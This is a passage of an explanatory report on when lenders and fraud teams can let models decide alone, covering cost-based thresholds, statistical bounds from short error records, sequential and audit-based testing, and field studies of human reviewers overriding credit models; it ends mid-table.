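Fraudsters also adapt to thresholds. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below the threshold at which the system intervenes, so they give past orders near it more weight when updating their model. Checking a very small payment can cost more than the check could save. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which covers AI agents that spend money, the median payment is $0.007 and a human review is assumed to cost $1.

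### What false refusals cost

A mistaken cost ratio leads to a mistaken threshold. Suppose the lender with the 10% threshold has overlooked £1,000 of later business, so a false refusal costs £2,000. The threshold should then be 2,000 / 11,000, or about 18%. For an applicant with a 14% risk, refusal has an expected cost of £1,720 and approval £1,260, so the lender loses £460 on average by refusing each such applicant.

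Published ratios for fraud differ by far more than this, so a bank can't assume that one of them will fit its own case. *SecureBank* counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 2%, and describes the figure as an experimental assumption. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) applies a weight of 13 to reflect customers lost through wrongly declined payments, arguing that those customers' long-term value far exceeds the loss from one fraud. If a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as 13, the threshold is about 93%.

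The BBVA test came closer to measuring these costs. The bank lost an estimated €319,422 in fees to the old system's false alarms and €125,138 to the frauds it missed. Each missed fraud cost about 24 times as much as each false alarm, but there were 61 times as many false alarms. Wedge and colleagues took the number of alarms and the amounts from real transactions, then assumed that the bank lost half the blocked sales and would have earned a 1.75% fee on them. Every card in the test had a history of fraud, so the totals don't represent the bank's normal traffic. The estimate also leaves out the cost of losing customers, which the researchers planned to study next.

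The best-known figure in this area is much larger but less useful. Javelin, a research firm, estimated that US cardholders had almost $118 billion of payments wrongly declined in a year. Wedge and colleagues compared this with $9 billion of card fraud. But the $118 billion is the value of the payments, and many of those customers will have paid another way. Under Wedge and colleagues' assumptions, card issuers would lose about $1 billion in fees. Javelin also found that 39% of declined cardholders said they had abandoned the card. Losing those customers could cost issuers more than the lost fees, but people's accounts of why they stopped using a card are weak evidence.

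In a South African experiment, a lender approved some rejected loan applicants at random. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports that these loans appear to have been profitable, so at least some of the original refusals had cost the lender money.

### Costs that customers bear

The experiment in South Africa also measured how much refusal harmed the applicants. Six to twelve months after applying, those who received a second chance at a loan were more likely to have work and less likely to be hungry or poor than those who did not. Most of the loans were for four months at an annual rate of 200%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Approval does not always help this much. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) found more mixed effects in Manila, where borrowing households worked less, put more into education and held less formal insurance.

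A lender's accounts don't show the harm its errors do to customers. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house they were about to buy, while the bank loses the profit from one customer. When a bank wrongly closes an account, it saves itself some work, but the customer may have nowhere to receive wages.

A lender can put a price on these harms and add them to the matrix. Elkan allows this, since costs need not be monetary. If a wrongly refused applicant loses £1,500, the total cost of a false refusal is £2,500 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 22%. Borrowers who default are also harmed, through debt collection and damaged credit records. If that harm is worth £3,000, a false approval costs £12,000 and the threshold falls to about 17%. A lender that counts only the harm from refusal will approve some people who would be better off without the loan.

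A firm may put too low a price on an injury because someone else suffers it. Adding up costs can also let many trivial savings outweigh a disaster for one person. If a fraud rule saves 100,000 customers 50p each, those savings cover ten wrongly closed accounts priced at £5,000 each, even if one of the account holders then can't pay the rent. People who find this unacceptable want strict limits on some harms, however large the savings.

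Defenders of assigning costs to errors can answer that a limit on one kind of error implies relative costs anyway. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) study fraud in bank account applications in *FiFAR*, where a wrong refusal can leave someone without an account or credit. They allow the model to refuse 5% of honest applicants and catch as much fraud as possible within that limit, and they acknowledge that this implies a relationship between the two costs. Their threshold is a score of 0.051. If the scores were calibrated, that threshold would imply that a missed fraud is about 19 times as costly as a wrongly refused account. An absolute ban on wrong refusals wouldn't work either, because a bank could obey it only by accepting every fraudster who applied.

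The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it leaves out what happens when conditions change. If losses from each fraud double, a bank that relies on prices will lower its threshold and refuse more honest people. A bank with a 5% limit has to find another solution, such as a better model, and sometimes it can. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* reports that a system Microsoft built to maximise long-term profit reduced both fraud losses and wrong rejections between 2016 and 2018.

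It is sensible to put a price on harms that money can repair and set limits on those it can't. The board should see the price that each limit implies and apply the limits to each group of customers separately, because models trained on the data in *FiFAR* tend to raise more false alerts about people aged 50 or over. Some limits can concern how the bank treats people instead of how often it errs. For example, a bank could let its model freeze outgoing payments but require a person to review the case before incoming wages are refused.

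### A cap on severe losses

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so multiplying both by 1,000 leaves it at 10%. Suppose a lender with £8 million of capital is considering a £12 million loan to a property developer, funded mostly with borrowed money. The loan would earn £1 million if repaid and lose £9 million if not. At a 2% risk of default, the expected profit is £800,000 and the rule is to approve. But the lender would also accept a 2% chance of insolvency, because the loss would exceed its capital. If it made ten such loans one after another, the chance of at least one default would be about 18%. The expected profit over the ten loans includes profits from later loans that an insolvent lender would never make.

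Small loans can create the same danger if many go bad together, for instance because one fault affects all of them. Correlation between defaults doesn't change the expected total loss, but it makes the worst years much worse.

A firm therefore needs a second criterion, a cap on severe loss. It decides how much it could lose and still carry on, and how small the chance of losing more than that must be. It then chooses the design with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the cap. Suppose autonomous lending has an expected cost of £600,000 a year and a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than £8 million, while decision support has an expected cost of £1 million a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a loss. A board that will accept a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 has to choose decision support, and the added protection costs it £400,000 a year.

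Butler and colleagues' system at Amazon lets the business set a maximum for fraud losses or for the number of investigations. It calculates in advance a set of model settings, none of which can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, so staff can choose a different setting when a limit changes. But a maximum for ordinary fraud losses doesn't by itself control the risk of a rare disaster.

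Most firms have too little history to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance directly, but they can still limit the damage. If a model may lend at most £2 million a day and staff can reliably detect and stop a serious fault within three days, the fault can affect at most £6 million of loans. Even if the lender recovered nothing, it would still have £2 million of its £8 million capital left.

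## What a short record can and cannot prove

Suppose a bank's payment agent has made 300 payments without a mistake. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the bank can't confidently rule out an error rate of 1%. If a wrong payment costs £2,000 on average, the expected loss at that rate is £20 per payment.

To find what a clean record does rule out, let p be the true error rate and n the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

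(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has made n payments without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 error-free payments the bound is 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The 95% means that if the bank calculated this bound for many agents, the true error rate would exceed it for at most about one in 20 of them.

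Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence of harm from treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. A bank that learns of wrong payments only from complaints may have a clean record because nobody has complained yet.

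The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. If only 30 of the agent's 300 payments were above £10,000, the bound for large payments is nearly 10%. A bank that wants the agent to make large payments on its own therefore needs a record of large payments.

Some error rates are too low for any test to establish. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion runs without a failure to confirm. It suggests instead proving mathematically that a program is correct on most inputs and testing only the rest. A bank can do something similar with hard limits. If the payment system rejects every payee that the customer hasn't approved, the bank doesn't have to test whether the agent could pay anyone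 else.

Upper bounds on error rates also become too pessimistic when a firm combines them, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose an agent completes 300 ten-step tasks without an error. The upper bound is 1% for the whole task and also 1% for each step, but combining the ten step bounds gives almost 10% for the task.

### Records that contain errors

If there are k errors in n cases, the exact upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors falls to 5%:

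Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases went wrong. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a clean record. Statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson bound, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. Three errors in 300 cases give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

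Each error means that the firm needs a longer record to show the same thing:

| Errors in the record | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Meeting a lower standard takes far fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of systems trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

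A good model can easily fail a short test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If the bank runs 773 cases and accepts up to three errors, its chance of passing rises to about 46%. A bank that wants to reject fewer good models has to collect more cases than the minimum.

A bound covers only what the firm has measured. *READY or Not* (2026) estimates how often a system succeeds when software handles some cases and people review the others. It uses 375 test cases to calculate an exact bound for the software's part, but it assumes a success rate for the reviewers and gives no confidence level for that rate. If the reviewers do worse than assumed, the bound for the whole system is wrong.

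Bank supervisors have long had to judge models on about a year of results. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes a "traffic-light" test for models of trading risk in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than the forecast, over 250 trading days. A sound model should have two or three exceptions over that period.

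| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | Sound model (1% of days) | Poor model (2% of days) | Worse model (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The last three columns give the chance that each model ends up in each zone. A sound model falls outside the green zone about one year in nine, while a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions stays in it 44% of the time. Moving the boundary makes one of these errors rarer but the other more common. If supervisors rejected models with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 1.4% of sound models but accept 37.5% of those with exceptions on 3% of days. The Basel Committee therefore decided against a single cut-off.

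Under the Basel Committee's rules, a red result almost certainly indicates a problem, and a green result does not in itself suggest one. An amber result is inconclusive, so before acting, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information. Meanwhile, the bank must hold more capital for each extra exception. A firm could treat an AI model the same way by deciding in advance how many errors will lead to closer review and how many to suspension.

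The percentages in the table assume that the 250 days are independent. In a market crisis, several exceptions may come in the same fortnight.

### Why the record is shorter than the case count

The lender in the first section has six months of results on three-year loans. Even if it has made 6,000 loans, it knows the final outcome only for the few borrowers who have already defaulted or repaid early. In Jansen and colleagues' data on car loans, the risk of default peaked about two years into the loan. Early arrears can warn of later defaults, but the lender first has to use older loans to check how well arrears at six months predict eventual default.

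The second difficulty is that loans made in the same month are exposed to the same economic conditions. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 12 monthly groups of 1,000 loans and a correlation of just 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 12,000 loans provide about as much evidence as 1,100 independent ones.

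Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, developed a method for lenders whose borrowers rarely default. Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C. If nobody has defaulted, the observed default rate is zero in every grade.

The only assumption is that the ranking is correct, so A is no riskier than B, and B is no riskier than C. A's default rate is therefore at its highest possible value when all three grades are equally risky. In that case, all 800 clean records count as evidence about A, and the 95% upper bound is 0.37%. A's own 100 borrowers alone would give a bound of about 3%. The same reasoning for B uses the 700 borrowers in B and C. C can use only its own 300 borrowers, so its bound is the 1% from the rule of three.

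Borrowers' defaults are also linked. To allow for this, Pluto and Tasche model the change in each borrower's assets as

√ρ × (a shared economic factor) + √(1 − ρ) × (the borrower's own luck),

and count a default when the total falls below a fixed level. They set ρ at 12%, the lowest value that the Basel rules of the time used for companies. The table gives their 95% bounds for the annual default rate.

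| Record | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults in one year, independent | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| No defaults in one year, correlated | 1.31% | 1.45% | 2.78% |
| Two defaults in B and one in C in one year, independent | 0.97% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| Two defaults in B and one in C in one year, correlated | 3.42% | 3.77% | 4.41% |
| No defaults in five years, correlated | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.37% |

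Correlation raises the bound for A after one clean year from 0.37% to 1.31%. About 230 independent borrowers would give the same bound, so the shared economy has in effect removed more than two-thirds of the record. Extending the clean record from one year to five cuts the bound to about an eighth of its one-year value, although it provides at most five times as many annual observations. Extra years help so much because each brings new economic conditions. The improvement depends on how closely one year resembles the next, and Pluto and Tasche describe their settings as purely illustrative.

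They leave the choice of confidence level open but favour moderate ones. At 50%, the bound for A after one year without defaults is 0.09% if defaults are independent, a quarter of the 95% figure. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2013) reports that many banks now use upper bounds for these portfolios but still argue with supervisors about the right confidence level. It proposes instead treating every default rate as equally likely before seeing the data, then taking the mean of the updated distribution. For the agent with 300 error-free payments, that gives an estimated error rate of about 0.33%.

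That avoids choosing a confidence level, but the starting assumption now affects the answer. Another standard "neutral" assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.17% for the same record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that firms should instead use what they already know about the risk, and warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions when used in later calculations. For example, a bank that treats 1% as the agent's expected error rate may keep a manual process that makes more mistakes than the agent would. It is sensible to use the best estimate to compare expected costs and the upper bound to check whether the error rate is within a limit.

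After an update to the model or its prompt, the old record counts for less, because it describes a different system. The firm can recover some of that evidence by running both versions on the same past cases. If they make identical decisions in 3,000 representative cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they differ in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The new version's error rate is then at most 0.1 percentage points above the old version's 95% upper bound, though with only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong. If the two versions often disagree, someone has to find out which one was right.

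### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Fraud teams have a milder version, because a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent.

Suppose underwriters approved 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of those borrowers, or 5%, defaulted. A new model would have approved the same 7,000 people plus 1,000 the underwriters refused. The default rate under the model would have been 4.4% if all of the extra 1,000 had repaid, and 16.9% if all of them had defaulted. Testing the model on the 7,000 known loans can't narrow that range by itself.

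The extra 1,000 would probably repay less reliably than approved borrowers with the same scores. An underwriter may have approved someone with a poor score because of a fact outside the data, such as a letter confirming a new job. The poor scorers who got loans would then be safer than the ones who didn't, and a model that uses only the score data can't distinguish between the two groups.

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. Under the earlier cost matrix, a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £9,000. If the sampled applicants have a 25% risk of default, each loan loses £1,500 on average, so 300 loans cost £450,000. After three years, the lender learns the group's default rate to within about five percentage points. Some of the borrowers will also be left with debts they can't pay.

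Sampling only applicants near the threshold is cheaper. At a 12% risk of default, 300 loans cost about £60,000, though they provide no direct evidence about riskier applicants. The loss may also be smaller than expected, as Karlan and Zinman's South African experiment suggests.

The other remedy uses lenient decisions the lender has already made. Suppose one underwriter approved 90% of applicants and the model would approve 80%. The lender takes the loans this underwriter approved and removes those the model scores as riskiest, until the remaining loans equal 80% of the underwriter's applicants. Their default rate estimates how the model would have done. This costs no new money, but it works only if the lender assigned applicants to underwriters more or less at random and the model would also have refused nearly everyone the lenient underwriter refused. One underwriter's files may also be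 too few for a useful bound. A lender could instead use a past period of easy lending, but those results would come from a different economy.

### Checking until the results look good

An ordinary 95% bound is valid for one check at a sample size the firm chose in advance. Suppose a bank tests an agent against a 1% limit and uses the earlier table several times. It passes the agent if there are no errors in the first 299 cases. Otherwise it checks again after 473 cases, allowing one error, after 628, allowing two, and after 773, allowing three.

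Each check has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true error rate is 1%, but over four checks, the agent's chance of passing at least one is about 11%. If the bank kept checking indefinitely, it would almost certainly pass the agent eventually. A manager who extends a pilot until the figures improve is making the same mistake, perhaps without realising it.

One solution is to divide the 5% among the checks in advance. A common schedule gives check number t a share of 6/(π²t²), because these shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. The first check gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The agent then needs 348 clean cases instead of 299 to pass at the first check, but the total chance of wrongly passing it stays below 5%.

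Another sequential test lets the bank check after every case. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is 1% or more. The bank starts with an imaginary £1 stake. It could, for example, multiply the stake by 0.998/0.99 after each correct case and by 0.2 after each error. If the true error rate is 1%, the stake stays the same on average, and at higher rates it shrinks. In both cases, the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank checks. The bank passes the agent if the stake reaches £20, which takes 373 correct cases in a row. Each error means the agent needs about 200 more correct cases to pass.

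Trying many versions causes the same problem as checking many times. If a firm tests 20 prompts on 300 cases each, and every prompt has a true error rate of 1% with errors independent of the others, there is about a 63% chance that at least one prompt makes no errors. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 prompts would raise the requirement to about 600 clean cases for each. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) deals with this by jointly testing all its candidate rules for releasing AI answers, then picking the one with the highest estimated automation rate among those that pass. It tests each rule using expert checks of the answers that rule would release, because easier or harder answers would give the wrong error rate.

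### Fresh audits of fraud decisions

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, August 2026) brings many of these problems together in a procedure for deciding which transactions a fraud model may handle alone. The model approves transactions with low scores and blocks those with high scores, while people review the rest. The bank also audits a random sample of transactions, with each equally likely to be chosen whatever its score. An audit establishes whether the transaction was fraudulent, although the result may arrive days later.

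For each possible threshold, the bank calculates

upper bound from the audits + (allowed rise in risk per day × average age of the audits in days).

The model may act alone only if the total is within a set limit, such as 2% fraud among automatic approvals. The bank then uses the most permissive threshold that keeps the total within that limit.

The second term is necessary because audits cover only the past. Deng proves that past results and current scores can't guarantee today's error rate by themselves. The records could be exactly the same whether the model is making no errors today or only errors, so the bank has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change.

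On one day in the tests, the bank had 6,643 completed audits of transactions below a certain threshold, and 85 of those transactions, or 1.28%, were fraudulent. An ordinary 95% upper bound on the fraud rate would be about 1.5%, but the procedure gave 1.91% because its bounds must hold together across every day, up to 40 thresholds for each action, and both approving and blocking. That was within the 2% limit with no allowance for rising risk. But the audits were 15 days old on average, so an allowance of just 0.01 percentage points a day would have ruled out this threshold. The model approved 2,777 transactions and people reviewed the other 490. Of the approved transactions, 308 needed an audit, which brought the total workload to 798 of 3,267 transactions, or 24.4%. Of the automatic approvals, 1.48% later proved fraudulent.

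The statistical guarantee keeps the chance of ever authorising an action whose true risk exceeds its limit below a level the bank chooses. It holds only if the model stays fixed, the audits are random and the bank picks the period they cover without looking at the errors. The assumed limit on rising risk (the allowance) must also be right. In one simulation of unsafe cases, ignoring a real rise in risk led to wrong authorisations up to 99.96% of the time. Using the correct allowance cut this to about 4%. An allowance 50% too high almost eliminated wrong authorisations but reduced the share of safe cases that passed from 29.5% to 1.2%.

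Deng tested the procedure on online payments, two days of European card transactions and a set of bitcoin transactions. With no allowance for rising risk, the average results were:

| Data | Fraud limit for approvals | Handled automatically | Reviewed or audited by people | Fraud among automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.4% |
| Card transactions | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.01% |
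| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.9% |

The automation and review rates add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automatic decisions. Automatic blocking passed only on the bitcoin dataset, so on the other two the model could approve transactions on its own but not block them.

These rates fall quickly once the bank allows for change. For online payments, an allowance of 1% of the limit per day, or 0.02 percentage points, cut automation from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% of the limit per day, only 5.4% remained. The result depends largely on the allowance, but Deng found the earlier data too sparse to set it, so a bank would have to rely on judgement. Deng predicted that the largest allowance would end automation in a separate test on a million synthetic account applications, but the model still handled 99.2% of them automatically, compared with 99.3% with no allowance.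 No single allowance can therefore serve as a standard trigger for returning cases to people.

A simpler policy that set a threshold once and kept it also stayed within the fraud limits on average. It needed more review than Deng's procedure for online payments (26.3% against 24.1%), but much less for card transactions (29.1% against 46.0%). Deng's procedure adds a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, but these tests don't show that it reduces fraud enough to justify the extra work. The guarantee also covers only the number of frauds, not their value. Among automatically approved card transactions, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the transaction count.

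Auditing more transactions can reduce the total share that people handle. In a comparison using online payments, people handled 27.0% of transactions at a 5% audit rate but 23.2% at a 10% rate, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At a 30% rate, the audits themselves raised the share to 37.6%. Averages can also mislead managers planning staff levels. For card transactions, a team able to review half of all transactions would have had too much work in about 41% of the hourly periods.

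A lender can copy only part of this method. An auditor can investigate whether a payment was fraudulent, but no investigation can show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. For approved three-year loans, most of the complete results would be about three years old, so an allowance of half a percentage point a year would use up 1.5 points of the limit.

Deng simulated the audits and delays using public data, and every simulated audit returned the dataset's label. Human auditors sometimes miss fraud, and a bank that counts the missed cases as honest payments will calculate an upper bound that is too low.

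## What human reviewers add and what they miss

A reviewer changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the model. Some disagreements correct an error, while others replace a good decision with a bad one. Review is worth having if the corrections save more than the combined cost of the new errors and the reviewers' time.

Suppose a model recommends approving 8,000 loans and underwriters refuse 300 of them, of which 60 would have defaulted and 240 would have been repaid. At the earlier costs of £9,000 for a false approval and £1,000 for a false refusal, the underwriters save £540,000 and lose £240,000. If each of the 8,000 reviews costs £25, the lender gains £100,000 overall. If the underwriters had refused only 35 loans that would have defaulted, along with the same 240 good ones, the lender would have lost £125,000.

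When underwriters refused loans the model had approved, they made the lender money even though four in five of those refusals were mistakes. The threshold at these costs is 10%, so the lender gains if more than one in ten of the refusals is right. An underwriter who approves loans the model refused has to be right more than nine times in ten.

Reviewers who reduce a weak model's errors can increase a strong model's. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of a model's errors and spoil 2% of its correct decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, they remove 60 and add 18, which leaves 58. If a better model makes only 20 errors, they remove 12 and add about 20, so the total rises to about 28. Once the model's error rate falls below about 3.2%, these reviewers do more harm than good.

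*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most outside finance. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. A bank that gives its underwriters a model may therefore get better decisions than before, but worse ones than the model would have made alone.

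### A machine alone against people alone

To test its automated underwriting system, a large American car lender randomly assigned applications to either the system or its human underwriters. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. In the 2021 version of their study, Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested. The system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. In the version published in 2025, the researchers again reported a 10.2% profit gap and gave the default gap as 6.8% of the underwriters' rate, which matches the earlier 1.6 points.

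Some of the extra profit came from the machine charging about 0.44 percentage points more interest. The profit figures cover only the loans the lender made, so they don't show whether the higher rates drove any customers away. They also leave out the underwriters' wages, and including those would widen the profit gap.

Experienced underwriters did worst on difficult applications. On simple, low-risk loans, they performed about as well as the model. Among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the model's advantage was about 4.2 points of profit, compared with 1.8 points among other borrowers. A lender that automates the easy loans and keeps the hard ones for people could have this backwards, unless its people can get information the model doesn't have.

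The experiment compares full automation with human underwriting, so it can't show how well the underwriters would have done if they had seen the machine's recommendations and made the final decision themselves. Most firms mean this arrangement when they talk about decision support.

### More discretion against less

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to a platform that gives each customer a machine-generated risk score and a recommended credit limit. Half of the firms, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the limit to reflect their own knowledge.

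The other half had some discretion too. Firms' actual lending differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, and some could depart from it if a senior manager agreed. The slider raised the typical departure by 18% relative to the firms without it. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and doesn't show how the score would have performed by itself.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among the firms with the slider. A default here means a bill that was current one month and up to 30 days late the next, which is much less serious than stopping repayment on a three-year loan. Two months is also a short period, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

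Almost all of the benefit came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that had such accounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now extract much of what a loan officer used to learn about a small firm, as long as the firm leaves some trace online.

Discretion led to worse payment records where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. However, the firms with the slider also saw their orders grow by 68% more than the others. The credit score measured only risk, but people at these firms may also have considered sales and accepted late payment to win business. If so, a bank that judged the firms on arrears alone would have counted a commercial decision as an error.

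### A few good overrides

In *The Power of Disagreement*, people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the people had about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The combination performed better than either the algorithm or the people alone.

The researcher Tian Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gain came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper and lists rising sales and falling debts among its main factors. An evaluator who notices the mismatch has a specific reason to look again, rather than a general feeling that the algorithm is too strict.

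Showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse. The combination mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without substantially increasing risky approvals. Lu's account doesn't quantify the gain, so a lender can't tell from it whether the improvement would cover the evaluators' pay.

Giving reviewers more information can also help. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports on a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. A reviewer who has the explanations but no information to check them against can only judge whether they sound plausible.

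Reviewers can also improve loan pricing. Lending Club randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person after its algorithm had set their interest rates. *Second Opinions* finds that, among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those who went through human review ended up with higher rates. The increases predicted default beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The study attributes this link to reviewers spotting hidden risk, although a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default. The finding is evidence that the reviewers knew something useful, but it doesn't establish that the lender earned enough from it to cover their pay.

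### The lender that brought its loan officers back

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried three ways of deciding loan applications. Loan officers decided every application from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided them all from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the loans the lender approved in 2024.

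The company changed back for two reasons. Chinese regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for a risky borrower by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected conversations and local knowledge to matter more. Neither reason is evidence that the AI had performed badly under the old conditions.

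The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the case at random to one of its officers, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation and has to write down why.

The officers approved every loan in the sample, including the 61% that the AI had recommended refusing. On average, they set limits 27% higher than the AI recommended, interest rates of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and terms of about 25 months instead of 17. One officer said that after ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model".

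The researchers estimate that the officers raised profits slightly on average. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. The officers' average contribution was 0.2% of the amount borrowed, and they reduced the profit in about 43% of loans. An average officer approved 792 loans in the year, so a gain of 1,044 yuan per loan comes to roughly 830,000 yuan per officer, before accounting for the officer's pay and the time spent on refusals.

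### How the officers' contribution was calculated

Nobody can observe what the company would have earned by following the AI, so Chen and colleagues estimated it. In one example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer granted 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan in profit.

Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much and repaid it in the same pattern. At the AI's higher rate, a loan of 50,000 yuan would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is

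(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = 2.44%.

The AI's smaller loan would have earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% against 5.9%. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the same terms, following the AI would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been negative. The officer added value only if that money would otherwise have gone unlent. This matters for the whole study because differences in loan size account for most of the measured contribution.

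Two more assumptions favour the officers. The first is that a larger loan is no more likely to default than a smaller one. The second is that, where the AI recommended refusal, the money would have gone to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that person would have repaid exactly as the real borrower did. If the AI was right to recommend refusing a borrower who later stopped paying, the replacement is assumed to stop paying too, so the figures leave out most of the officer's mistake.

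The sample includes only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants, so it has no data on good borrowers whom both the AI and the officers turned away. The company almost always recovered the principal, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to aggressive debt collection, including pressure through relatives and business associates, and to the absence of personal bankruptcy in China. A lender elsewhere could lose much more on a bad override.

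The study is also observational. The company did not randomly exempt any applications from the officers' review, so nobody knows how full automation would have performed in 2024. The officers' average contribution is therefore weak evidence that they paid for themselves. The study is more useful for comparing the conditions in which officers did better or worse.

### Useful conversations, personal ties and tired officers

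The table converts Chen and colleagues' main results into percentage points of the amount borrowed. For scale, the officers' average contribution was 0.2 points.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that relatives would support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | 25.3% | +0.4 |
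| An existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on the number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| The staff member handling the application worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.6 |
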